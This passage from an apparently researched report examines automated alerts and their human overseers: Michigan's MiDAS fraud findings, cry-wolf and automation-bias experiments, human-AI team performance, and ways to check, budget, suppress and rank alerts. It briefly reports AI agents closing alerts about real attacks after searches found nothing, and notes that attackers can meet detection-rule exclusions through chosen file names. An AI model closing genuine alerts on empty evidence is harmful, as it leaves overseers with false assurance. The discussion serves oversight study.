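The error rate was half as high in cases that involved staff, but the two groups may have differed from the start, because the computer did not choose at random which cases to pass to investigators. If it referred those with the strongest evidence of fraud, more of them would have been upheld on review whatever the staff did. If it referred the most difficult cases, the staff may have reduced errors by more than half. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) adds that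 the cases involving staff had also involved contact with the claimant. Any benefit could have come from hearing the claimant's explanation rather than from an official looking at the file.

A reversal also did not always mean that the claimant was innocent. Partway through the review of the second group, Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that 72% of the reversals were due to averaged wages. The agency reversed those findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers were often slow to do. Some of the claimants may have worked in weeks when they said they had not, but the agency could no longer prove it.

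The same 72% helps explain why so many errors got past staff. Averaging wages was the agency's own practice, so an official who checked a finding against the averaged wages would have found the same discrepancy as MiDAS and agreed with the finding. Another 15% of the reversals followed new information from claimants whom the agency had managed to contact. In 7.5%, the agency had received the information after its original decision but had not considered it until the review.

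Appeals corrected few of the errors. People had resolved 4,955 findings through appeals, about 7% of the total. The agency reviewed the rest and reversed about 44,000 of them, or 70%. It was reviewing its own decisions under pressure from Congress and the courts, so an outside reviewer might have reached somewhat different figures, though an agency has little reason to exaggerate its own mistakes.

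### Penalties, refunds and the settlement

The state collected penalties from many of these people before it admitted the mistakes. WXYZ, a Detroit television station, reported that they lost tax refunds and had money taken from their wages. In July 2017, Michigan dropped criminal charges against 186 people. The following month, the agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

A lawsuit by claimants ended in a $20 million settlement. University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) says they had waited nearly nine years for it, and that MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people. That number may be too high, because in May 2017 the agency used the same figure for everyone whose case was under review, including people whose fraud findings it later confirmed. By August it had raised that total to 49,910, but it did not say how many of them had a finding reversed. The Associated Press used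 a more cautious figure of at least 20,000.

The agency stopped using the computer to decide fraud cases in August 2015. It later awarded Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS, according to Bridge Michigan.

### Why a person in the process is not enough

Allegheny's screeners could often correct a wrong score because they had information from outside the tool, time to read it and the authority to disagree, although they needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss the highest scores. In Michigan, most findings had no reviewer. Of the findings that staff had worked on, 44% were not upheld on a second review. The state's published accounts do not cover how long staff spent on a case or how easily they could dismiss it, so it is unclear whether they properly investigated or mostly approved what the computer had found.

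The two cases cannot show which of these conditions matters most, because the agencies differed in too many other ways. A high score in Allegheny led to an investigation, which gave the county another chance to find that nothing was wrong. In Michigan the flag became a finding of fraud, and the claimant had to appeal to get it changed. Nobody has reviewed Allegheny's flags one by one, as Michigan reviewed its fraud findings, so Allegheny has no equivalent of the 85% or the 44%.

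The evidence of bias and inconsistency in Allegheny is a good reason to limit discretion, but removing discretion would have left the tool's larger racial gap in place. Requiring a supervisor's approval is a compromise, since staff can still reject a flag but have to justify doing so to someone else. It works less well if the supervisor sees only the score and the screener's opinion, because telling a sound override from a biased one would require knowing what the caller said and what the records contain.

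Michigan has since committed to having trained staff review every potential fraud case, under a federal court agreement described in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). This will help someone like the woman in the wage example only if the reviewer asks her employer which weeks she worked.

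## What experiments show about people who receive false alarms

When someone at work ignores a correct alert, it is often hard to tell why. The security team at Target may have stopped trusting its detection system, while the East Palestine analyst was busy with alerts about other trains. Experiments can separate these causes because researchers decide how many alarms people receive, how many are false and what else people have to do at the time.

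### Distrust, overload and habituation

Alert fatigue could come from learned distrust, often called the "cry wolf" effect, in which people who have received many false alarms stop believing new ones. If so, how they respond to an alarm should depend on the share of alarms that are false, even when alarms are infrequent.

Overload is a different problem, in which more alerts arrive than people can handle properly. It should get worse as alerts or other work pile up and ease when the queue shortens, even if the alerts are no more accurate.

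Habituation is a weaker reaction to something familiar. It should make people respond less to an alert that looks or sounds the same every time, even if that alert is always correct. Changing how the alert looks or sounds should restore the response.

These explanations can all apply to the same person, but they call for different remedies. For example, hiring more staff will clear a backlog, but the new staff will not believe alerts from a detector that is nearly always wrong.

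### Matching an alarm's reliability

Early work on distrust measured fear. In *Cry Wolf*, Breznitz (1984) described experiments in which he warned volunteers of an electric shock and then cancelled the threat. When he warned them again, they reacted less strongly. He also tested whether explaining the cause of a false alarm could restore the credibility of the next warning. Fear is only an indirect guide to behaviour, since people who feel little fear may still act on a warning. But *False alarms and near misses* (2023), a UCL Warning Research Centre briefing on disaster warnings, reports that people also become less likely to act in advance of hazards with many false alarms.

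In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) measured how often people responded to alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of participants responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, a behaviour known as probability matching. The other 10% responded either to every alarm or to none.

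Probability matching works badly when people cannot tell one alarm from another. Suppose 30% of alarms are true and both kinds of mistake are equally serious. Someone who ignores every alarm will be right 70% of the time, but someone who matches by responding to a random 30% will be right only 58% of the time (they respond to 30% of the true alarms and ignore 70% of the false ones). If a miss is far worse than a false alarm, the best policy is to respond to every alarm.

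Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, found that fewer people match their response rate to the share of alarms that are correct than group averages suggest. They asked 56 students to run a simulated chemical plant while an alarm system checked the quality of its product. The share of alarms that were correct, called the positive predictive value (PPV), was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on the group. The students practised with the system, learned its exact error rates and had no way to check an alarm. They gained as many points for a right response as they lost for a wrong one.

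By the second round, students whose alarms were true 10% of the time responded to about 16% of them, while those whose alarms were true 70% or 90% of the time responded to nearly all. These averages looked much like matching, in which people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are true, but individual students varied. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to nearly all.

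Ignoring the alarms was a reasonable way to earn points for most of the 16 who did so, and it left them more time for their other task. A cry-wolf effect can therefore be a rational response to a poor alarm system, although a real plant would lose far more from a missed fault than these students did.

### When people can check

The same researchers then gave 80 other students a way to check each alarm against accurate data. Each check took about eight seconds and interrupted their other work. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, most students checked nearly every alarm, and none ignored them all.

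Students with the least reliable alarms judged them most accurately. They were right about 98% of alarms when the PPV was 10%, compared with 87% when it was 90%, because students with reliable alarms often responded without checking. Checking took time from the other task, in which students completed about 61 orders when the PPV was 50% or less, compared with 75 in the experiment without checks.

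Manzey and colleagues found that extra work affected students' checking more than a slower check did. When they made each check take about 14 seconds, most of another 60 students still checked, and only three ignored more than 80% of their alarms. In a final experiment, they kept the original checking procedure but added a third task. Students then began to accept alarms without checking at lower levels of reliability, and direct acceptance became the most common response at a PPV of 70% as well as 90%.

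This helps explain why the same false-alarm rate might do little harm in one workplace and a lot in another. A nurse who can reach the patient in a minute has less reason to ignore a doubtful alert than an analyst who would have to stop a train to check one. But the students knew the check would always give the right answer, and they worked for only minutes, so people might not keep checking as faithfully through a year of night shifts.

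### False alarms compared with misses

Researchers distinguish two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance means acting when it sounds, and reliance means getting on with other work while it is silent. In theory, false alarms should reduce compliance, and misses should reduce reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to report when the gauge went outside a permitted range, which happened in 40 of the 80 trials. Some students had no alarm, some had a perfect one, and the rest had one of two alarms that were right in 60% of trials:

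| Students' alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Failures without an alarm | Average time to report a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | none | 40 | 0.8 seconds |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.9 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.9 seconds |

Students with the false-alarm-prone system were the slowest and the worst at telling failures from normal readings. They reported 93% of the failures it flagged, but the delay suggests that they read the gauge first. They also accepted about a third of the false alarms as real. Students with the miss-prone system responded to its few alarms as quickly as those with a perfect system, and they caught 95% of the failures it missed.

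The false alarms seem to have reduced reliance as well. The system that gave them never missed a failure, so the students could have ignored the gauge whenever the alarm was silent. Yet even before any alarm sounded, they steered less accurately than students with a perfect alarm, which suggests that they were looking at the gauge. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, an earlier eye-tracking experiment with simulated drone flights by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, found a similar shift of attention.

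Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice a false alarm more easily than a miss, and may conclude that the whole system is unreliable. The number of alarms may also have distracted the false-alarm group, which heard 72, while the miss-prone group heard eight. The experiment cannot distinguish the effects of this distraction from those of distrust.

Manzey and colleagues found no sign that false alarms reduced reliance. But the students in their first experiment had nothing to look at while the alarm was silent, so they could show less reliance only by reporting faults without an alarm. The effect of false alarms on reliance may depend on whether people have something to check.

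The comparison also involved only about eight students per group, and a failure occurred in half the trials. It is therefore weak evidence for raising an alarm threshold in a hospital or refinery, where a missed problem can kill someone. It does show that false alarms can harm a person's other work, an effect designers will overlook if they count only the time spent answering alarms.

### The 70% estimate

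An unreliable alarm can be worse than none. Wickens and Dixon (2007) tried to estimate how reliable an automated aid must be to avoid this, and *Separation Management*, a report for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) by Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), describes their method. Wickens and Dixon scored 35 comparisons from 16 studies by whether people did significantly better or worse with an aid than without it, then fitted a line relating the scores to the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero at a reliability of 70% (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%), so aids below about 70% were more likely to harm performance than improve it.

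Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with stricter rules about which comparisons to include and a measure of the size of each difference. Using 34 comparisons from 12 studies, they estimated the crossover at 65%, with an interval of 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies included results in which the aid did harm. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks, and without them there would have been no crossover to estimate.

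A more serious difficulty for supervisors is that "reliability" here means overall accuracy, which includes the cases where the aid correctly gives no alert. Where problems are rare, almost any detector will reach 70%, including the imaginary factory detector, whose alerts are mostly false.

The FAA team faced this problem when it assessed software that predicts when two aircraft will come too close. The software passed the team's 65% mark if all its correct silences were counted and failed if none were. The team also looked for a minimum PPV but found no reliable relationship between PPV and how much an aid helped. In one visual search task, an aid with a PPV of 23% improved performance considerably, while the false-alarm-prone gauge alarm, with a PPV of 56%, made performance worse. The 70% figure is best read as a summary of a few laboratory experiments, not as a standard that a buyer can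 apply to a supplier's detector.

### Repeated reminders in New York clinics

Laboratory sessions are too short to show what happens after thousands of alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at community clinics in and around New York. Over three and a half years, the clinicians received nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and about 326,000 warnings about drug interactions or allergies. The typical clinician accepted about a fifth of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

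Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. Acceptance fell by a further 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, which suggests that overload came from too many alerts per patient rather than a busy schedule.

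Ancker and colleagues tested habituation by following six new reminders. Acceptance fell after an early peak for only one, a flu vaccination reminder, and by late in the season many patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere. This is limited evidence against habituation, because six reminders are few and the clinicians had already seen thousands of others in the same format. The researchers also cite a study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

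The result for repeats has more than one possible explanation. The researchers counted repeats as uninformative alerts that add to overload, but people might also dismiss them because they are familiar or have been wrong before. Some dismissals were surely correct. If a patient has refused a vaccine, for example, the same reminder at the next visit gives the doctor no new information. Clinicians overrode 88% of repeats when they had overridden the first reminder, compared with 52% when they had accepted it. Nobody reviewed whether each decision was right, so a lower acceptance rate does not prove worse care.

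Some experimental evidence for overload comes from public health messaging. Ancker and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which each extra message a week cut the odds that people remembered a message's content by 41%.

Most evidence from hospitals does not separate the effect of frequent alerts from the effect of false ones, because systems that raise many alerts also tend to raise many false ones. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review, found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerts from patient monitors. These effects included staff ignoring alarms or deliberately switching them off. Distrust may even reduce the feeling of fatigue. Some clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that useless alerts did not tire them because they no longer relied on the alerts. A survey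 that asks staff how tired they are of alerts could therefore miss people who have stopped paying attention to them.

### Air traffic controllers who did not cry wolf

The best-known evidence against a general cry-wolf effect comes from air traffic control. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) used radar records to study 495 alerts warning American controllers that two aircraft might come too close. They found that 45% of the alerts were false, and that this share ranged from 28% to 58% across centres.

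The researchers found no evidence that controllers at the centres with the most false alerts missed more true alerts or responded to them later, as would be expected if false alerts bred distrust. Those centres did have more alerts that nobody acted on, but there was no sign that the extra ones were true. A companion paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, reports that the centres with more false alerts did not have more aircraft that came too close together.

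Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared, because they were watching the radar and had seen the conflict coming. The alert was a backup to their judgement, and they could quickly compare it with the aircraft on the screen. This resembles the experiment in which students stopped ignoring alarms once they could check them. The controllers' alerts were also true more than half the time, far more often than most of the sepsis or security alerts described earlier, so the study cannot show how controllers would have responded to a system that was wrong 95% of the time.

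Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, had three experienced controllers review all 315 short-term conflict alerts from 11 months of a system's operation in West Africa. They judged 313 (99.4%) to be false. In 229 cases, the system had treated one aircraft as two because the aircraft's radar and satellite-based positions did not match.

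Of 26 controllers who answered a survey, 73% said they analysed these alerts before acknowledging them, and 27% said they simply suppressed them. The system produced only about one such alert a day, so distrust explains the suppression better than the number of alerts does. Diack and colleagues report no incidents, and suggest that the controllers could rely on their own anticipation and on other, more accurate alerts. But with only two true alerts in the period, nobody can tell whether the controllers who suppressed alerts would have missed a real conflict.

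### Trusting the system too much

A person who believes every alarm will also make mistakes. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, asked students to monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit and gave some of the students an automated aid. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to point out, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed most of its wrong recommendations, even though other instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it.

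In Rein and colleagues' analysis, that aid was right 88% of the time but gave no overall benefit. An aid can be well above the 70% mark and still not help people, because the problems it causes them to miss offset those it helps them find.

Automation bias can grow as a system improves. In an experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students whose alarms were 90% reliable often accepted them without checking, and so made more mistakes about alarms than students whose alarms were nearly always false. Skipping a check was understandable, because checking took time and would usually have confirmed the alarm.

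*Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) uses the phrase "apparent over-reliance" for cases such as an operator who fails to react. An operator who looks lazy afterwards may have been dividing attention reasonably between several jobs, which is one reason to be careful about blaming the person. Telling people to be more vigilant will not help much if they have no time to check.

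### Missing what is rarely there

People also miss rare things when no machine is involved. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in images resembling luggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% of the images did. People who almost never find a target tend to decide sooner that it is absent.

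The students watching the gauge had a failure in every second trial, whereas a supervisor may wait weeks for one. Someone who caught 95% of the failures that the alarm missed in a laboratory would therefore probably catch a smaller share at work.

It also means that alerts can be useful even when most of them are false. In the factory example, a supervisor who looks only at flagged readings encounters faults more than 40 times as often as one who looks at every reading, so should be less inclined to assume that a reading is normal. Unflagged readings are even less likely to contain a fault than readings overall, so faults among them are harder to find.

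### Whether a person and an AI beat the better of the two

Supervision is often justified by the idea that a person and a machine will catch each other's mistakes. The gauge experiment allows a direct comparison, because Dixon and colleagues report a score for how well students distinguished failures from normal readings. A score of zero means guessing. The same formula, with the researchers' own adjustment for perfect results, gives a score for each alarm by itself:

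| Alarm | Alarm alone | Students without an alarm | Students with the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 4.5 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Prone to false alarms | 1.4 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Prone to misses | 1.4 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

In every case, the students and the alarm together scored lower than whichever of the two did better alone. Students sometimes overruled even the perfect alarm, although the researchers had told them it was perfect. With so few students, the exact scores are uncertain, and the gap between the miss-prone group and the students without an alarm could be due to chance.

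Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, found a similar pattern across 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. People with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, especially on decision tasks. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

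The AI in those experiments is several years old, but better AI does not remove the difficulty. If a detector becomes more accurate than its supervisor at reading the same chart, the supervisor's corrections are more likely to be mistakes.

Later work suggests that what people know makes an important difference, which the average doesn't show. The social workers in the Colorado trial had read the new allegation as well as the risk score, and Grimon and Mills estimate that they did better with the score than it would have done alone. The raters studied by Shi and colleagues did worse on questions the model got wrong if they had seen its answers. A supervisor who only looks at the AI's chart again is in the position of Shi's raters, while one who has spoken to the machine's operator is closer to the social workers.

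Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations and confidence scores, which designers often hope will help people decide when to overrule an AI, made no significant difference on average. Shi's raters saw short reasons with the model's answers, but its mistakes evidently still misled them.

People can make poor use of an automated aid even when its answers come with confidence scores, which should help them decide which answers to doubt. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants received a yes-or-no judgement from a fairly accurate aid, with an estimate of its certainty. They combined this with their own judgement so poorly that their results were close to those of the least efficient strategies the researchers modelled. They seem to have given the aid too little weight, which is the opposite of automation bias. Pairs of people working together combined their judgements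 much more efficiently.

Chowdhury and Tanvir's simulation of security analysts tested fixed rules in place of people. One rule escalated alerts with raw scores above 70%, and the other escalated alerts with scores above 9% that had been corrected to match the real frequency of attacks. Because the threshold changed along with the displayed scores, most of the improvement may have come from escalating more alerts. The second rule also escalated any alert with a corrected score between 45% and 55% as a safeguard for uncertain predictions, but this could never change a decision because those alerts were already far above the 9% threshold.

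## How to check an alert and reduce false ones

People in the experiments coped best with false alarms when they could check each one against other evidence. A supervisor at work may also have to keep people safe during the check and tell others the result. A sensible order is:

1. If delay could be dangerous, make the situation safe.
2. Confirm the signal with a source that does not depend on the detector's own sensor, image or records.
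3. Look for a known harmless cause that fits the time and place of the alert.
4. Look at the trend, to see whether the reading is rising, steady or returning to normal.
5. Decide whether to act, dismiss the alert or check again at a set time.
6. Tell everyone who received the alert.
7. Record the decision and the reason for it.

The cases above support the individual steps, but they do not test the sequence as a whole.

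Checking an independent source comes before looking for a harmless cause because a supervisor who has already thought of a harmless explanation may not bother to look at the machine. A check that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would have found a real problem if there were one. The AI agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested often closed alerts about real attacks after searches that returned no records.

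It helps to list the possible explanations for an alert before choosing one. Martin-Loeches and Cai (2026), in *From Sentiment to Signal*, propose an intensive care alert for patients whose measurements look worse than the staff's notes imply. They give five possible reasons for the mismatch: staff have missed a deterioration, staff know about it but have not written it down, the notes are out of date, a measurement is wrong, or the model has made a mistake. In the second case the patient really is getting worse, but the staff learn nothing new from the alert.

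They would also wait to see whether the mismatch lasts until someone next writes a note, unless the measurements are changing fast. Waiting filters out brief glitches, but at East Palestine the next reading came about a minute before the derailment. A supervisor who waits should set a time for the next check, and make it soon if a real problem could worsen quickly.

Telling everyone is a separate step because a correct decision can fail to reach the people who need it. At Kenwood High School, for example, the principal missed the cancellation. A cancellation should go out the same way as the alert, and anyone about to pass an alert on should first ask whether it is still active.

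The record should contain enough detail for a colleague to judge the decision later. "Restarted at 2 p.m., portable meter normal, check again at 4 p.m." is more useful than "false alarm". Overrides, where a person departs from what the system flagged or recommended, need the same detail. The record should also name who made the decision, so the organisation can check its overrides for bias.

### When to act before checking

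A supervisor should act before checking an alert when waiting could cause serious harm and the precaution is quick and easy to reverse. Examples include pausing a conveyor, slowing a train and moving people away from a suspected gas leak. Some procedures also require immediate action when a reading exceeds a set limit, and any review of those procedures should wait until the emergency is over.

In less obvious cases, the precaution is worthwhile if the probability of a real problem, multiplied by the extra harm from delay, exceeds the cost of the precaution. Suppose 4.3% of alerts are real and waiting ten minutes would add $30,000 to the damage from a real fault. The expected harm from waiting is about $1,290, which justifies a pause that costs $1,000.

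Some precautions that supervisors take while checking an alert can harm people. Sending armed police to a student or stopping a claimant's benefits therefore needs stronger evidence than pausing a machine does.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth making when:

probability of a real problem × loss avoided > cost of the check

If a check costs $500 in labour and lost production, and finding a fault early avoids a $20,000 loss, the break-even probability is $500 divided by $20,000, or 2.5%. The imaginary factory detector's alerts have a PPV of 4.3%, so checking them avoids an average loss of about $860 per check and is worthwhile, even though about 96 in 100 checks will find nothing wrong.

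Checking a real alert may not prevent the full loss. If a check catches 90% of real faults and an early repair prevents only half the damage, checking a real alert saves $9,000 on average. The break-even probability then rises to about 5.6%, and checking a typical alert now costs more than it saves.

The 4.3% is also an average over all alerts. The figure may be well below the break-even point for an alert during a planned restart, and is probably far above it for an alert from a machine that smells of burning oil.

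### When there are more alerts than time

The rule applies to one alert at a time, but the factory supervisor receives about 209 in an eight-hour shift, or one every 2.3 minutes. If each check takes ten minutes, one person can check only 48 alerts, even without a break. A random 48 would include about two of the nine faults that the detector flagged.

Checking all 209 alerts would take about 35 hours, which is more than four people can work in one full shift. It would cost about $104,000 and avoid $180,000 in losses. On these figures, the company should hire the extra people if the $500 per check includes their wages.

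If it cannot, raising the threshold can help staff find more faults, even though the detector misses more. At the higher setting described in the first section, the detector flags seven faults instead of nine but raises only about 57 alerts. The supervisor can check 48 of those and will find about six faults, compared with two at the original setting.

### Agreeing on an alert budget

Martin-Loeches and Cai recommend that the staff who will receive the alerts agree on an acceptable number before developers train the model. In their example, a model scores each patient in a 20-bed intensive care unit six times a day. If 5% of the 120 daily scores trigger an alert, staff receive six alerts a day, or about 2,190 a year. With a PPV of 20%, about five of the six will need no action.

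Staff might instead accept at most two alerts a day, with at least one in three worth acting on (a PPV of at least 33%). The model could then raise alerts on no more than 1.7% of scores. Developers would try to find as many deteriorating patients as possible within those limits. The numbers are only illustrations, and nobody has yet tested the proposed alert on patients. Suitable limits depend on staffing, how disruptive an alert is and the harm from missing a deteriorating patient.

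When each type of alert has its own limit, the combined number of alerts can still be surprisingly high. Yuan, Kabir and colleagues (2025) simulated alarms for nine symptoms that might worsen after cancer treatment in *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms*. They allowed each symptom's system to raise an alarm before 10% of treatments, a rate the cancer doctors on the team considered manageable. Together, the nine systems raised at least one alarm before 35.7% of treatments.

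The researchers then tried a shared limit of 10%, with the same risk threshold for every symptom. This produced no alarms for nausea or anxiety, the two symptoms that worsened least often. But under the separate limits, the odds of an emergency visit had been 2.7 times as high after an anxiety alarm as without one, the largest increase for any symptom clearly linked to such visits. A shared limit can therefore prevent useful alarms because the problems they predict are uncommon.

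A budget also works better as a guide to setting the threshold than as a cap that discards every alert beyond it. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) replayed an intrusion detector's scores with such caps. In one test, a cap of ten discarded both alerts about an attack because earlier alerts had filled the queue. In another, a cap of ten kept the alerts about both attacks, but a cap of five missed both. These are only two examples, but problems often arrive in bursts, so staff need a plan for days when alerts exceed the budget.

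### Silent trials and local thresholds

To set a threshold that fits the alert budget, a team needs to know how many alerts the detector will raise at its own site. The team can find out with a silent trial, in which the system runs on live data but staff do not see the results. Epic's sepsis model went through such a trial at the Tufts hospitals.

Other hospitals have used the same method. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a trial in which an AI system's findings were hidden from radiologists. The results were then used to choose the system's settings and prepare safety documents. A London children's hospital stored a model's predictions of how long 1,052 heart patients would stay, then compared the predictions with the patients' actual stays, according to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and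 patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*.

A silent trial cannot show how staff will respond to alerts, and someone still has to check which of the hidden alerts were real. If real problems are extremely rare, the trial may measure only the false alerts. A school could run a gun detector silently for a year and learn nothing about its sensitivity if nobody brought a gun. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of AI in healthcare, notes that silent trial methods vary widely and lack formal guidance, so a supplier's statement that its product passed one may not mean much by itself.

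Local results matter because the same model can perform very differently from one place to another. When Yuan and colleagues tested their system at 82 cancer centres in Ontario, its AUROC for loss of appetite ranged from 0.32, worse than guessing, to 0.77. Some of the extremes may be due to chance at small centres, but for six of the nine symptoms the variation was larger than chance would explain. A local threshold can control the number of alerts at each centre, but it doesn't improve how well the model ranks patients.

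A system may also need to learn what is normal for different times, places and customers. Mumtaz (2026), in *Teaching an Algorithm to Filter False Flags*, describes an auditor's attempt to find fraud at a company that rents out kitchens for delivery orders. The first model flagged 47% of transactions, mostly from busy periods such as Friday dinner. Its training data included a big promotion and COVID-19 lockdowns, so it had not learned what an ordinary week looked like. The team removed the promotional periods from the data and trained the model separately by weekday, time, location and how long the customer had been ordering. The false-positive rate fell to 12%, then to 3% after months of weekly reviews with staff.

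These are the auditor's own figures, and he gives none for the fraud that the system missed. Defining normal narrowly can also hide fraud. If the same fraud has happened in one kitchen every Friday for months, a model trained on that kitchen's Fridays may classify it as normal.

### Grouping and ranking alerts

A team that cannot check every alert can start with those most likely to be real. One way to find them is to combine alerts about the same computer or person. A crashed PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic may each be harmless, but all three on one computer in a day could indicate an attack.

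Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested this approach on eight sets of security alerts, mostly from test networks. Their system raises an alert's rank when, for example, many different rules flag the same computer around the same time. In the set where real alerts were rarest, 44 of 9,186 were real. The top 10% of the ranking contained 43 of them, compared with about 29 when the researchers ranked alerts by the severity level each rule's writer had chosen. Even so, more than 95% of the alerts in the top 10% were false.

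The result depends on waiting for later alerts, because the system ranked each alert using those that came after it as well as those before. When Uetz and colleagues allowed only earlier alerts, the average AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.75, little better than the 0.72 for severity levels. A live system can update its ranking as new alerts arrive, but an analyst who needs to act immediately will get much less help from it.

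A ranking can also put the real alerts last. In one dataset, ranking rare types of alert first, on the plausible assumption that they are more suspicious, put almost every real alert below the false ones. Ranking by the number of nearby alerts worked almost perfectly. The attack had evidently set off the same rules many times, so its alerts were not rare. The learned model in *CT0* likewise did far worse than a simple count. A team should therefore test a ranking on known past problems and occasionally check alerts from the bottom of the list.

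### Suppressing alerts from known causes

Staff know the cause of some false alerts in advance, such as the French power company's scheduled reactor shutdowns, and software can suppress those alerts automatically. A good suppression rule covers only the affected equipment and ends when the work does. A broader rule can hide real problems, as the simulation of muting sepsis alerts for eight hours showed.

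Alerts tend to stay suppressed after the reason for suppressing them has gone. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) examined nine years of changes to a large public collection of security detection rules. When a rule raises too many false alerts, its maintainers often add an exclusion, a condition under which the rule raises no alert. For example, one rule for detecting deleted or disabled system tasks raised an alert whenever Microsoft's antivirus software upgraded itself, so a maintainer excluded every action by a machine's own account.

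Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them only 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. Many may still be justified, because the harmless software still behaves the same way. But exclusions lasted just as long on rules that were the collection's only protection against a type of attack, though there were only 71 of these. The researchers suggest that exclusions persist because people review a rule when it raises alerts, and an exclusion stops the alerts that would prompt a review.

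Attackers can sometimes take advantage of this. An attacker without special access could meet about 64% of the exclusions based on file locations by choosing a suitable file name. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran recommend starting a review with exclusions that are both broad and easy to meet, which make up about 12% of the total. Setting an expiry date on each new exclusion would also force someone to decide whether to renew it.

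### Why a dismissed alert may not be false

Training a detector on dismissed alerts can help it recognise harmless activity, but people sometimes dismiss alerts wrongly. At the kitchen company, the system flagged a restaurant manager's cousin who had ordered to as many as five addresses with three payment methods. Staff wanted to dismiss the flag because he was a regular customer. Then Mumtaz showed them several weeks of orders, which made it clear that he was also regularly using discount codes meant for new customers. If the company had retrained the system on the staff's first judgement, the system would have learned to ignore him.

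The risk is greater when staff have no time to check. The factory supervisor who examines 48 alerts leaves 161 unexamined, including about seven of the nine real faults that the detector flagged. If the software marks all 161 as false when the shift ends, about 96% of those labels will be correct, but the seven faults will be labelled "normal". A model retrained on these labels may stop raising alerts about similar faults. The number of false alerts will probably fall too, so the change may look like an improvement.

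A correct alert can also look false when staff act on it and prevent the problem, as may have happened with the river and tide alert at the French power company. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* warns that this kind of feedback changes the data hospitals collect once staff begin to act on a model's predictions.

Separate labels for different kinds of dismissal would prevent many of these mistakes:

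| What happened | How to use it in retraining |
|---|---|
| An independent check found no problem | Treat as normal, after allowing time for a hidden fault to appear |
| Staff found a known harmless cause | Treat as normal only under the same conditions |
| Staff already knew about a real problem | Treat as real |
| Staff acted and no harm followed | Ask an expert to review it, or leave it out |
| Nobody checked | Leave it out |

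Labelling alerts carefully takes time, so a team may want to label only those that would improve the detector most. Ndichu and colleagues describe a method that has analysts label the alerts most likely to affect decisions. It used their labels about three times as efficiently, but only in a simulation.

Mumtaz got better information from staff by describing how a transaction differed from the customer's usual orders and asking them to help explain it, instead of telling them it was fraud. They began to reply with details, such as that an order was for a company event. A reviewer can check those details, whereas "we know him" mostly shows that staff trust the customer.

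### Checking cases that raised no alert

To find problems that a detector never flagged, people need to check a sample of the cases it passed, because even perfect labels on alerts cover only the cases it flagged. Sophos does this with the security alerts its AI closes.

RTInsights' *When the Monitoring AI Is Usually Right, Your Team Stops Watching* (2026), an opinion article by a consultant, recommends giving this job to someone who does not also have to clear the live queue. It also suggests tracking how often people verify the system's confident decisions and how often that changes the outcome. If staff verify less and less, either the system has improved or they have stopped checking, and only an independent sample can show which.

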